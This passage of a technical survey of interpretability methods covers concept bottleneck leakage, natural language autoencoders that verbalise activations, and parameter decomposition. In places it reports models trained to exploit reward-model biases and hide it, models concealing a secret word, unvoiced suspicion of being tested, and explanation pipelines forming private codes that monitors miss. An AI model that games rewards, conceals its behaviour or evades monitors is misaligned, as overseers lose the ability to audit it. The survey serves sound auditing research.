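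Measures computed from the concept scores miss any information that reaches the label by another route. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested an energy-based model, which predicts the label from a general encoding of the image until someone intervenes. Hidden information can therefore reach the label without passing through the concept scores.

### The missing bottleneck

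Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training loss. The concept loss rewards each score for containing everything about its concept, but no term penalises it for containing anything else. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss.

Leakage is therefore the reverse of posterior collapse, since the code holds too much information. A floor on information, such as free bits, would not help because a leaking score already exceeds it. Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty on the excess. If *z*ⱼ is the internal value behind the score for concept *j*, and *x* is the image, the penalty is

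$$\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)$$

The encoder adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to *z*ⱼ, and the target distribution *q* is centred at 3 if the concept is present and at −3 if it is absent. This is the VAE's KL term with a separate prior for each value of the concept, and it collapses everything in the score except the concept itself. The noise also obscures small differences between scores. Scores of 0.91 and 0.93 correspond to *z*ⱼ values of 2.31 and 2.59, which the head could use to tell the two species apart only 55% of the time.

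An older remedy, hard concepts, rounds each score to 0 or 1 before the head receives it. Both remedies can have serious drawbacks. The table shows how much the internal values reduce uncertainty about factors missing from the concept list, beyond what the true concepts explain. It also shows how accurately each model predicts the label. All figures are percentages. The concept embedding model in the third row represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number.

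| Model | Shapes: leaked | Shapes: accuracy | CIFAR-10: leaked | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CUB: leaked | CUB: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5 | 100.0 | 19.8 | 72.1 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| Standard bottleneck | 18.1 | 100.0 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Concept embeddings | 15.8 | 100.0 | 27.2 | 73.1 | 3.9 | 77.5 |
| Hard concepts (stochastic version) | 21.8 | 29.7 | 18.3 | 62.3 | 3.6 | 73.5 |
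| Information penalty, low | 2.5 | 100.0 | 18.0 | 72.4 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Information penalty, high | 0.0 | 30.1 | 17.6 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

The shapes task is to identify one of four shapes from concepts that contain almost no information about shape. Without leakage, accuracy is about 30%, so the standard model's perfect accuracy comes mostly from hidden information. The model with the low penalty also has perfect accuracy, so its concept scores must still carry the label, even though its measured leakage is only 2.5%. The leakage measure covers the colours of the floor and walls but not the shape itself, so a low value doesn't show that the label information is gone.

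Hard concepts leave the extra information in the internal values but prevent the head from using it. Rounding can still let a code through, though. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found leakage even with hard concepts, although it was weaker. If the encoder and head train together, for example, the encoder could learn to signal one species by marking its wing as missing. Parisini and colleagues avoid this by training the encoder only on concept labels and the head only on true concepts, and their leakage scores for such models were close to zero. Neither this separation nor the information penalty uses an adversary.

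Some recent models have no bottleneck for a simpler reason. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that if both the encoder and the head are linear, they combine into a single linear classifier:

$$W_f\,(W_c\, h) = W h$$

Here *h* is the vector of image features from a pretrained network. With enough concepts, the head can undo the encoder's transformation, so the concept names don't matter. Linear models of this kind exceeded 85% accuracy on images from 100 classes when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

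With a nonlinear layer added to the encoder, replacing sensible concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the layer forces predictions to pass through the concepts. But the model reached 85% with sensible concepts, so it still reached roughly 60% with random strings, when guessing would give 1%. Although the layer makes the concept names matter, the concept scores evidently still carry a lot of information unrelated to the names.

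### The case for leakage

Leakage helps a model more when the concept list is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list, so the model may encode that information in the score for grade. When they removed concepts from the list, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. It also rose in 7 of 9 comparisons when a linear head had to learn a label that depended nonlinearly on the concepts.

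*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept lists are usually incomplete and that some leakage is then necessary. If the image contains information about the label that the concepts lack, faithful concept scores cannot supply it. In models trained on CUB with only 22 concepts, one without leakage reached 47.6% accuracy, while a hybrid with 500 additional unlabelled activations reached 73.3%. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well.

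He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means the extra part of the code contains all the information about the label that the concepts lack. Localisation means the information about each listed concept sits in the part of the code that an intervention changes. To encourage both, he adds a full-intervention loss, which is the label loss after every listed concept is set to its true value.

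Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which activations had the largest weights in the two models' heads. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the hybrid's top five activations were also in the top five for the model without leakage. Without the full-intervention loss, the overlap was 2.0. This shows that the hybrid uses the listed concepts much as the model without leakage does, but it does not measure the combined contribution of the 500 unlabelled activations. That contribution must be large, since the hybrid is 26 points more accurate.

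The argument is still strong for designs that keep the extra information separate. In the wing example, an extra unlabelled activation could encode the species, so that the wing score reflects only the wing. A person would then know that part of the prediction has no explanation. The model without leakage would explain no more and would be less accurate. The argument is weaker when the extra information is inside the concept scores, because a person can't tell that part of the explanation is missing.

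### Correcting concepts by hand

Skirzyński and colleagues tested interventions on images of fictional robots, where they knew the exact rule that determined each robot's type. Correcting the concept scores raised a standard model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0% with the concepts from that rule, but lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6% with a concept list labelled by a vision-language model.

They then rounded each model's concept scores to 0 or 1. This doesn't change which concepts the model marks as present, but on the automatically produced concept sets, accuracy fell about as much as it did when the scores were corrected to the true values. These models were therefore relying on the exact scores, not just on which concepts were present. The test is useful in practice because it doesn't require the true concept values.

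Successful interventions are weaker evidence that a model is free of leakage. In a concept embedding model, an intervention swaps the "absent" vector for the "present" one, but the encoder computes both from the image, so hidden information can survive the swap. Parisini and colleagues found that such models can respond well to interventions while leaking heavily. In some of these models, the vector that a correct intervention selects held more information about the label than the other vector.

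*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proved that sufficiency and localisation don't guarantee helpful corrections. Suppose the label equals a single concept that is present half the time, the encoder gets it wrong on a random 10% of images, and an extra activation flags exactly those images. The head learns to reverse the concept whenever the flag is on, so it is always right, and sufficiency and localisation both hold exactly. When an expert corrects a wrong score, the flag stays on and the head reverses the corrected value, so every needed correction makes a right answer wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that the two conditions are not enough, because the outcome also depends on what the head has learned.

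Experts will rarely correct every concept, so the effect of correcting only some of them also matters. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 different lists of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the full-intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the sequences the label loss at some point rose above its value before any correction. This happened more often with lists that lacked more information about the label.

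Adding a penalty for any single randomly sampled correction that raises the loss reduced the share of harmful sequences to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Most of the remaining harm is therefore very small, though random sampling doesn't search for the most damaging corrections.

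## Text explanations of activations scored by reconstruction

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in free English and rebuilds the activation from that description, so it isn't limited to concepts listed in advance, as a concept bottleneck is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, after using it in the pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody has true descriptions of activations to compare the texts with, so the training score measures only how accurately the activation is rebuilt.

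### The training procedure

The explainer, called the verbalizer, is a copy of the language model under study. It receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reader, called the reconstructor, is a second copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. It reads the text and outputs a vector. For an activation *h* and a text *z*, training minimises

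$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\big[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\big]$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The researchers scale every activation to length one, so only its direction counts. They report fidelity as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here *h̄* is the mean activation. An FVE of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reader always guessed the mean.

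The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because its output is a series of word choices. It writes several texts about the same activation, and training makes the texts that give the reconstructor lower error more likely. The two networks learn together, as selectors and predictors do when they develop private codes.

When training started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer, which had never received an activation as input, wrote nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled while FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a snippet of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to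 produce the activation from the list. The warm start gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A KL term also penalizes the verbalizer for drifting from its warm-started version. Unlike a VAE's prior, that version's output depends on the input, so a verbalizer with zero penalty is still informative. The penalty changes the training objective, whereas the warm start, like KL annealing, affects only the path training takes.

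Yamaguchi and Nishida (2024), in *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, had already found that text explanations need a constraint of this kind. Their image classifier describes an image in text and predicts the label partly from that description. When they trained it on the labels alone, the descriptions easily collapsed. They prevented this by penalising descriptions that departed from what a frozen copy of the captioning model would write.

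Neither the warm start nor the penalty ensures that the text is true, because a false summary can look as much like a summary as a true one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough optimisation would probably turn the text into a private code, though they have not seen this in their warm-started runs.

### Evidence that the texts are informative

The researchers tested their verbalizers on five tasks where they could tell in advance what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though some gains were small. On a classification task, the Opus 4.6 verbalizer improved only from 83% to 86%.

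Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested explanations from four verbalizers that Anthropic had released for open models. A separate language model read the explanations and answered questions about the source text without seeing it. It identified properties of the source correctly 79% to 86% of the time and picked the true next 32 tokens out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. This model had never trained with the verbalizers, so the ordinary meaning of the words must carry at least this much information.

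Practical audits provide another kind of evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the text explanations of its activations repeatedly described the user as a Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

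In a more controlled test, an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model (a network that scores answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about the biases from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. With the verbalizer, the agent could find the root cause of the behavior without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a learned dictionary of features, did not reliably help.

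However, the verbalizer started as a copy of this model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. It may have written partly from that knowledge instead of from the activation. This possibility may not matter to an auditor looking for leads, but it weakens the result as evidence that the texts describe activations. But verbalizers for a later layer did not mention reward models, which suggests that the activation contributed something.

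Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, largely avoid this problem. They compared the activations of models that had learned to conceal a secret word with those of the original model. For most of these models, descriptions of the difference revealed the word. Because the autoencoder was built for the original model, the secret words presumably came from the activations rather than from the autoencoder itself.

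Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the texts for more than 5% of transcripts suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned this suspicion. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only tracked artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. The results of rewriting the prompts show that the texts follow some real difference between tests and ordinary use, but they don't show that the difference is a belief.

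### False claims

The texts also contain many false statements. For the Opus 4.6 verbalizer, the share of correct claims was 64% for the source's theme, 28% for named people or things, and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the texts for their themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring positions.

Lek and colleagues had a language model split each explanation into claims and check them against the source. Across the four released verbalizers, 76% to 93% of claims contradicted the source or had no support in it. One source gave a performer's real name, and a verbalizer produced three wrong names. Its explanation was still correct that the passage was about somebody's real name, which probably helped the reconstructor.

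Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek and colleagues retrained verbalizers for three open models, false claims and writing defects both increased as FVE rose. An index combining false claims and defects correlated with FVE at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. The direction of this relationship is worrying, but the size of the correlations means little because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

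Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one. Among false claims, losing one related to the source hurt more than losing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that a score that rewarded closeness to the topic would produce this pattern, because true claims are the closest on average. This seems a better reading than that the score tracks truth, which would not explain why false claims help more when they are on topic.

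### Starting from false descriptions

One experiment, which Lek and colleagues cite, tested how much the final texts depend on the warm start. The experimenters trained verbalizers for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on altered summaries. They first added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its texts with this sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it from all of them within the first 100 of about 780 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without carrying information about any of them. The experimenters also wove affectionate metaphors about Carthage into the summaries, and nearly all of these disappeared from the verbalizer's texts within 200 steps.

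They then asked Claude to write summaries that were wrong on purpose:

| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately wrong summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Scoring by reconstruction therefore removes uninformative text but does little to correct false claims. The two verbalizers have almost the same fidelity, even though one makes plausible claims roughly ten times as often as the other.

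A partial explanation is that even the wrong summaries usually quoted the last words of the source correctly. A verbalizer that learned only from the paragraph about those last words reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also be a private code, varying with the source in a regular way that the reconstructor has learned to decode. The experiment does not separate these explanations. It also used a small model and a small dataset, and even its better verbalizer was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6.

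### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much reconstruction depends on each claim in an explanation. He took 1,517 specific claims written by the released Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer and replaced each with a false alternative, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. He calls a claim grounded if the replacement lowers the reconstruction score by more than a threshold. The score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match, and the unedited texts averaged 0.84. Only 2.1% of claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

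Changes to the whole text had much larger effects:

| Change to the text | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask function words such as "the" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle all words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

So the content words together matter a great deal, but hardly any single claim does. If a text states its theme several times, changing one mention leaves the others in place, so the test can miss claims that carry information. Dingeto treats 2% as a lower bound for reasons like this. In a control where he knew the activation contained a topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time.

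The measured rate of grounding also depends on the quality of the edits. One language model he tried often rewrote the surrounding text along with the claim, which made grounding look about seven times as common. His reported figures use another model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

Most of the missing details are not in the activation. Dingeto fitted probes, which are simple linear decoders that read a property from an activation. Corrected for chance, their accuracy was about 6% for specific facts and 18% for the general topic. The verbalizer apparently fills the gaps with plausible details, and the objective doesn't penalise it for this.

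### Private codes in template stories

To know exactly what an activation contains, Dingeto trained small language models on stories made from templates. In one template, a name, a place and an object appear before the point where he reads the activation, and an activity and an ending appear after it. The activation can't contain the activity or the ending, because the model hasn't reached them yet. Dingeto first trained each verbalizer on true descriptions.

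In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. In the verbalizer's explanation, she is at a market with a mirror, then paints and finds a shell. This explanation scored 0.94. Changing "Mia", the only true detail, lowered the score by 0.01, while changing "market" lowered it by 0.10, "mirror" by 0.11 and "paint" by 0.14. The reconstructor was using these three words for something other than their ordinary meaning.

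Such codes appeared in all five standard runs, despite the truthful warm start. The share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with an independent reader that had never trained on the verbalizer's texts. The share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23% in the parts of the story that carried codes. True claims stayed grounded, so the independent reader was not simply worse at reading.

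Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for private codes by paraphrasing their texts, shuffling the bullet points and translating them into French. None of these changes lowered FVE much, and the drops did not grow during training. But the changes preserve meaning, and the code in the stories depends on meaning. A paraphrase or French translation still says that Mia is at the market, so a reconstructor that has learned to use "market" as a signal for something else can probably decode either version. The tests are therefore good evidence against codes in wording or layout, but they can't rule out consistent use of false content.

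It is unclear how common such codes are in large models. The story models are tiny and have a fixed vocabulary. Dingeto himself attributes the released verbalizer's errors to missing information, and in Lek and colleagues' tests, the separate reader could answer most questions from the plain meaning of the texts.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Kevin Denamganaï uses a released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B to test separately whether a text identifies its activation and whether it supports a true account over a false one. His stand-in for a human monitor is the reconstructor, which converts each candidate text into a vector and selects the text whose vector is closest to the real activation. This substitution gives the method an advantage, since a human monitor never sees the activation and has not trained with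 the verbalizer.

When the alternatives were texts about other conversations, the original text won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then used near copies in which another model had changed a single claim, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of comparisons against these copies, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 conversations, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The altered texts still identified the right activation from among 40 in 94.9% of cases, almost exactly as often as the originals.

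The reconstruction misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word to make a claim false turns the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, but almost at right angles to the existing error, so the total error grows only to about 22.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim adds 1.78 degrees to the error on average. The score therefore penalises rewording a text about thirty times as much as making one of its claims false.

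The 60.2% figure depends on the strong assumption that the verbalizer's original text is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the released Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer's claims were unsupported or contradicted. If "trademark" and "copyright" are both wrong, even a perfect monitor has no basis for choosing between them, so the test may understate what the texts can do. The angles are firmer evidence because they show that changing one claim barely moves the reconstruction, whether or not the original claim was true.

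Denamganaï also had an outside model paraphrase the texts. Paraphrasing typically did 2.1% as much damage as substituting a text about another activation, and he concludes that the pair has no private dialect. As with the French translations, this doesn't rule out a code that uses false content.

### Would quoting the source be optimal?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also expected that explanations might fail by copying the source text. The reconstructor has the same early layers as the model under study, so given the exact text, it could repeat the model's computation and get nearly the same activation. With unlimited space, quoting the whole source would score close to the best possible, but it would be useless to an auditor, who already has the source.

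The verbalizer can't quote every source in full, because its texts are under 500 tokens and many sources are longer. But an activation depends heavily on the most recent words. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the source and got an FVE of 0.64. In a separate, informal experiment, a reconstructor given the last 64 tokens reached 0.81. Quoting a sentence or two would therefore score as well as the published explanations.

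Recovering those words from a single activation is difficult for the verbalizer. The same informal experiment trained one to quote the last 64 tokens. It did this badly and had an FVE of 0.19 after the warm start, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary verbalizer. Reinforcement learning then raised its FVE to 0.67, about the same as the ordinary verbalizer's. After this training, the verbalizer imitated the topic or tone of the source and often ended on the right word, but it made up most of the rest.

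The warm start also discourages quoting the source text. In Dingeto's tests, the released reconstructor scored 0.27 on the raw text and 0.84 on the verbalizer's explanations. A verbalizer that switched to quoting would lose reward until the reconstructor adapted.

Verbalizers quote more of the source text when they receive more activations. Bazzani and Mossing gave one version the activations at 12 consecutive positions, and its texts repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source on average, against 2.8 for the standard version. This version did not do noticeably worse on their final evaluations, but the increase in quoting suggests that copying is limited by the verbalizer's ability to recover the words, so better verbalizers may copy more.

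### Rewarding a distribution of activations

Lek and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reconstructor's having to give a single answer. If *μ*(*z*) is the average of the activations that a text *z* could describe, the lowest expected error for vectors of length one is

$$2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|$$

A text can therefore narrow down the possibilities without increasing the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The text "horizontal" rules out half the options, but left and right average to zero, so the expected error is 2 with or without the text.

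The proposed alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the text and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor must remove the noise. A text that describes the direction as horizontal now helps. The reward, computed by summing the denoising errors over many noise levels, approximates a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the text. In the example, the reward is about 0.69 nats, equal to the one bit of information in the text.

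| Model | Training | Source properties identified | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

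This is a clear improvement, but most claims are still unsupported. For two of the three models, the texts also became slightly less useful for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. The theory explains why some true information earns no reward, but it's less clear why fixing this should reduce false claims, since the new reward doesn't compare the text with the source either. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the runs may have contributed.

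### Training the model under study

Dingeto first rewarded the verbalizer for grounded sentences. It merged and rearranged its sentences, which raised the reward but left the share of grounded claims about the same. He also trained the language model to move its activations closer to their own reconstructions. This erased information that probes could previously read, because the easiest way to match a lossy reconstruction is to drop the information the reconstruction lacks.

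The repair that worked best trains the language model to keep chosen facts easy to read. His method, RECAP, attaches linear predictors to the model's activations and trains the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{heads}}$$

The first term is the ordinary language-modelling loss, and the second is the predictors' error on facts such as the place in a story. On the template stories, new verbalizers then output the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared in any of five runs. The language-modelling loss increased by 0.001 nats.

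Dingeto argues that codes can't form because the predictors read the activation directly, with no text in between. That explains why the predictors have no code, but the verbalizer and reconstructor still train together on the same reconstruction objective as before, so they could still form one. A likelier reason is that the true facts are now easy to read, so the truthful warm start already reconstructs well and departing from it would improve reconstruction only slightly.

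The method only partly carried over to Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. The share of stated words that were true rose from 6% to 44%, but the gap between grounded and true claims shrank only from 42 to 33 points. The method improved probes more than texts. A new probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% for the ordinary model.

Dingeto also tested this model against an adversary that replaced a true word in the text with a false one, choosing the replacement that kept the reconstruction score highest. These replacements lowered the score 87% less than random false words did, so the score is nearly useless for detecting false words. The probe still ranked true words above the adversary's replacements 95% of the time, compared with 51% on the ordinary model.

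RECAP protects only the facts that someone chose in advance. For other words, the probe did no better than it did on an ordinary model. Most of the gain also disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. And a fact can be easy to read from an activation without affecting what the model does.

### Fact-checking and earlier stopping

Bazzani and Mossing combined three changes to the standard recipe. Their verbalizer reads activations from 28 layers instead of one, receives a weighted summary of earlier positions, and gets an extra reward for accuracy during its last 50 training steps. To set this reward, a language model scores each text against the source and several sampled continuations. Together, the changes substantially increased the share of accurate claims without clearly harming most other abilities, though the verbalizer became less sensitive to concepts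 artificially added to the activations.

The accuracy reward has to be applied only briefly. Penalising false claims throughout training reduced them mainly by making the texts vague. One text described a Korean-language awards event at a university as an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". Such prolonged penalties move the texts towards an uninformative explanation, which contains few claims that could be false.

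Stopping earlier helps with some tasks and hurts others. All the evaluations that Bazzani and Mossing followed improved during the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, the texts kept getting better at revealing a secret word but became worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem. Reconstruction kept improving even as those two results got worse, so an auditor can't use FVE to decide where to stop.

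*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a two-stage method based on preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Choosing among finished texts helps much less. When Dingeto had a language model pick the most truthful of five texts, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

None of these repairs trains the verbalizer against an opponent. Denamganaï comes closest, suggesting a training term that rewards a text for separating true accounts from near copies with false claims. This would create adversarial pressure if an optimiser searched for the hardest near copies, but someone would have to know which accounts are true. A judge can check claims about the source text, but there is usually nothing to check against for claims about what a model plans or believes, which auditors care about most.

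## Splitting a network's weights into components and testing them by ablation

Parameter decomposition explains a network's weights instead of its activations, and anyone who has the network can test the explanation. If the method correctly identifies the components needed to process an input, removing any of the others should leave the output unchanged. But parameter decomposition also has degenerate solutions, and the test reveals them only if it includes the right ablations.

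### Rank-one components

A layer of a neural network multiplies the incoming activation by a matrix of weights, *W*. Parameter decomposition writes this matrix as a sum:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix. Its output points in the direction *U*_c and is proportional to how strongly the incoming activation points in the direction *V*_c. A matrix can be split into more of these components than it has rows or columns. This matters because networks seem to use superposition, packing more features or circuits into a layer than it has neurons by letting them overlap slightly.

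The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), used components that were each as large as the whole network, so it needed a great deal of memory. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) derived APD from the minimum description length principle, under which the best decomposition is the one that takes the fewest bits to describe. A setting called α controls how finely APD splits the network. At α = 0, all the components merge and the method returns the original weights, which is a copy in the sense of the first section.

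*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) switched to rank-one components and measured importance by ablation instead of estimating it from gradients, as APD had. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. Christensen and Smith (2025) extended SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy transformer and found components for concepts such as golf and basketball in GPT-2-small. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody using SPD had measured how badly a decomposition does under the worst possible ablations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains against such ablations.

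In SPD and VPD, a second network predicts the importance *g* of every component for each input, from 0 (removing the component does no harm) to 1 (the original network needs it). SPD used a tiny predictor for each component. VPD uses a single transformer that reads all the activations entering the decomposed matrices. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, compared with only 28 million decomposed weights in the original network.

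A predictor of that size could do much of the computation itself. Suppose one step of a network passes on a pair of numbers unchanged. Two components are enough to describe this step, and the network needs both for almost every input. A degenerate decomposition could have dozens of components, one for each direction the pair might point in, and the predictor could activate only the one that matches. This uses one component per input instead of two, but the predictor is now doing the computation through its choice of component, just as a selector can convey the label through its choice of words.

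### Masks and penalties

To test the importance values, the method multiplies each component by a mask:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

The number *r*_c is called the source. If a component has importance 1, its mask is 1 whatever the source. If it has importance 0, the mask equals the source, so the test can keep the component, remove it or scale it down. The reconstruction loss is the KL divergence between the original network's output and the output of the network with masked weights.

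Two penalties keep the importance values low. The minimality penalty adds up |*g*_c|^*p* over all components and averages the total over positions in the text. During VPD training, *p* falls from 2 to 0.4, which brings the penalty closer to a simple count of the components in use. The frequency penalty, which is new in VPD, charges extra for components that are in use often. If *s*_c is the sum of |*g*_c|^*p* over the *N* positions in a batch, the penalty is

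$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$$

Suppose one component does two unrelated jobs, each at four positions. Without the factor 1/*N*, the minimality penalty is 8 whether the jobs share a component or have one each. The frequency penalty is lower for the split, at 18.6 for two separate components and 25.4 for the shared one. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of this problem in practice, where some components seemed to have two unrelated roles, depending on whether the incoming activation pointed along *V*_c or against it.

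Each part of the objective excludes a different degenerate solution:

| Part of the objective | What could score well without it |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss | Marking every component as unimportant |
| Minimality penalty | Marking every component as important, so that the masks remove nothing |
| Requirement that components sum to the original weights | The components of a different network with the same outputs |
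| Rank-one components | One component containing the whole network |
| Frequency penalty | One component with several unrelated jobs |
| Sources that vary between 0 and 1 | A lookup table of the training data |

VPD meets the third requirement by giving each matrix a leftover component, equal to the original weights minus the sum of the other components. The leftover always has importance 0, and a further penalty keeps it small. Without varying sources, VPD could easily produce invented components, because the leftover could cancel any set of them.

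### The lookup table

The lookup table from the first section, with one invented component per training input, exploits the leftover in this way. For example, a model with two weights outputs 2*a* + *b* for an input (*a*, *b*), and its training data are (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1). The table shows what each component contributes to the output.

| Component | Weights | On (1, 1) | On (1, 2) | On (2, 1) |
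|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented for (1, 1) | (0, 3) | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Invented for (1, 2) | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Invented for (2, 1) | (0, 5) | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Leftover | (−2, −7) | −9 | −16 | −11 |
| Sum (the original model) | (2, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Each invented component gives the right answer on its own input, and the four components sum to the original weights. But we learn nothing about the model from them. Two of the three invented components leave out *a*, which has the larger weight, and anyone could have made them up from the outputs alone.

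The true decomposition has two components, (2, 0) and (0, 1), and needs both on every input. If the test always completely removed every unimportant component, the true decomposition and the lookup table would both reconstruct the outputs exactly, and the lookup table would score better because it uses only one component per input. The frequency penalty would increase its lead, because it totals 12 for the true components, each used three times, and 3 for the invented ones, each used once.

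On the input (1, 1), the lookup table passes two checks. Keeping only the first component gives 3, and keeping all of them also gives 3, because the contributions of the others (4, 5 and −9) cancel. It fails when the test keeps only some of the others. Adding the second component to the first gives 7, and adding the leftover to the first gives −6. If the importance values were right, the output would stay at 3 in both cases.

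Bushnaq and colleagues require unimportant components to be removable in any combination because they want explanations of single inputs to add up to an explanation of the whole network. If the first component explains (1, 1) and the second explains (1, 2), the two together should handle both inputs. In the lookup table, the two components together output 7 and 10 instead of 3 and 4.

Random masks would expose this lookup table almost immediately, so the example does not show that the test needs an adversary. If each source is a random number between 0 and 1, the typical error on (1, 1) is about 3.2, as large as the correct output. An adversary is useful for finding faults that appear only in a few combinations.

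### Random and adversarial masks

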